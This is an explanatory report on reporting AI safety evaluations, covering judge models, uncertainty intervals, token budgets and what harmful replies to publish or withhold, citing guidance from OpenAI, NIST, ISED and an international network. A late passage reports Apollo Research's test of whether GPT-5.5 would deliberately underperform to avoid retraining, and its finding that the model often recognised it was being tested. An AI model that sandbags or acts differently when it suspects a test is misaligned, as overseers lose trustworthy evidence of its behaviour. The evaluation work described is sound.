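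OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is mainly about agents that carry out multi-step tasks. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to describe the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget (including the number of tokens and attempts) and the checks for problems such as cheating. If a model's performance is still improving at the highest budget tested, OpenAI wants evaluators to report the result as performance under that budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. Similarly, if B's harmful-response rate is still rising at 512 tokens, the team should call it "the rate at 512 tokens".

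The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted broader, voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of researchers at Princeton University, discusses the details of the NIST draft. The draft covers statistical uncertainty, sensitivity analyses and qualified claims. It suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each test item as well as overall statistics, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that an analysis may not account for variation caused by prompt format.

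The Princeton researchers want evaluators to repeat every task and report how much each task's result varies. Of two models with the same average, one may always fail on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. Suppose B's overall rate of harmful replies is 28%. If B always gives them to the same 112 requests, its developer knows which requests to work on, and asking again doesn't help a malicious user. If B instead has a 28% chance of giving a harmful reply to any request, a user who asks ten times has a 96% chance of getting at least one.

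Later guidance goes into more detail about judges. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU. It recommends that evaluators compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also recommends that they log the target model's replies and the judge's assessments, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

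*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends publishing the judge's prompt and model version and explaining to what extent people checked its verdicts.

| Guidance | Judge | Output length | Uncertainty | Alternative results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiyom and colleagues | Name the judges and report their failures | Not given | Not given | Average two judges |
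| OpenAI | Describe the scoring method when comparing models | Report the token budget | Not on its list | Explain how confirmed cheating affected the score |
| International Network | Check against human labels and keep logs | Record the settings | Report standard errors or intervals | Consider several judges |
| ISED | Publish the prompt and version, and describe human checks | Report settings that could affect results | Give intervals in almost all cases | Not requested |

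The first row shows what Kaiyom and colleagues did, and the others show what the organisations recommend. None of the four includes the share of replies that were cut off or a margin for deciding whether a result depends on a choice, so a team that follows any one of them would leave out information readers need to assess the gap between A and B.

The International Network's document also excludes tests of safeguards, including refusal tests, and tests of how models tend to behave. Its advice about judges and logs would work just as well for harmful requests, but the network didn't write it for them.

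The team should add the confidence interval for the gap between A and B, so that readers don't have to guess it from the two models' separate intervals. ISED's post warns that two models with scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not really differ, because their intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference is uncertain. A's 95% interval runs from 16.1% to 23.9% and B's from 23.6% to 32.4%, so they overlap slightly. The interval for the gap still excludes zero, even without pairing (2.1 to 13.9 points).

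### What to do with dangerous replies

The most useful data for checking a judge are the replies it labelled harmful, but these may contain working instructions for causing harm. ISED recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous datasets, details of successful attacks, and test questions that developers could train on. It distinguishes between what evaluators should give to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer of the tested model.

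For A and B, the public version could include a description of the requests, the judge's prompt with any dangerous examples removed, and every label, listed by request number. A government institute could receive the requests and replies under an agreement, and each developer could receive its own model's harmful replies. With the labels alone, readers could still recalculate the rates, the paired intervals and the effect of changing the judge. If the team also published each request's category, readers could repeat these calculations leaving out one category at a time.

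The team can also publish a hash of each reply. An outside reviewer who receives the replies later can then check whether they are the ones the team had when it published the report. People can sometimes identify a short reply by hashing likely guesses, so the team should add a secret random string to each reply before hashing it and give the strings to the reviewer.

Readers can't tell from hashes and labels alone whether a reply was harmful. An independent group could label a random sample of the withheld replies from each model and publish how often it agreed with the judge. This would give readers some evidence about the judge's errors without releasing any dangerous text.

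Withholding too much information makes a result impossible to check. Kaiyom and colleagues point to a report in which the UK AI Safety Institute gave results for five language models without naming them. Outsiders couldn't repeat those tests even if they had the same requests and judge.

Keeping requests private also protects the benchmark, because developers may train later models on anything public. According to ISED, reducing this risk substantially requires withholding a large part of a test set. Releasing only a few example requests for A and B would therefore protect the benchmark better than releasing half of them, but outsiders would depend on a trusted body to repeat the test.

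### Longer reports and false reassurance

All this makes reports longer, but most readers need only the headline and the results table. The rest can go in a data file, and testing software can record much of it automatically. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. Saving the replies, labels and exact settings is probably the best first step, because nobody can recreate them once a provider has withdrawn a model. The random seed matters least because it barely changes the interval with 10,000 resamples.

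A long list of passed checks can also make a result look stronger than it is. Only one of the three checks on A and B gave a verdict of "not dependent". Suppose the team added four more: another random seed, 100,000 resamples, a standard formula instead of the bootstrap, and a limit of 2,048 tokens. It could then report that the result had passed five of seven checks. But the first three additions can't change the gap, and the fourth nearly repeats an earlier check.

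The report should therefore group checks by the choice they test and not give a total. It should also show the interval for each change. With a margin of 5 points, a check passes whether its interval is −2 to 0 or −4.9 to 4.9, but the first interval rules out much more.

Reports should present a passed check alongside any evidence that weakens it. OpenAI's playbook gives an example from Apollo Research, which tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model passed, answering all or nearly all the questions correctly. But Apollo found at least moderate signs in 52% of the samples that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the versions without those consequences. Readers need both results because the model might have behaved differently if it hadn't suspected a test.

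Finally, the team should list the choices it didn't test. For A and B, the three checks didn't vary the temperature, the system prompt or the number of replies per request. A line under the table should name these settings, so that readers don't assume the result would hold under different ones.
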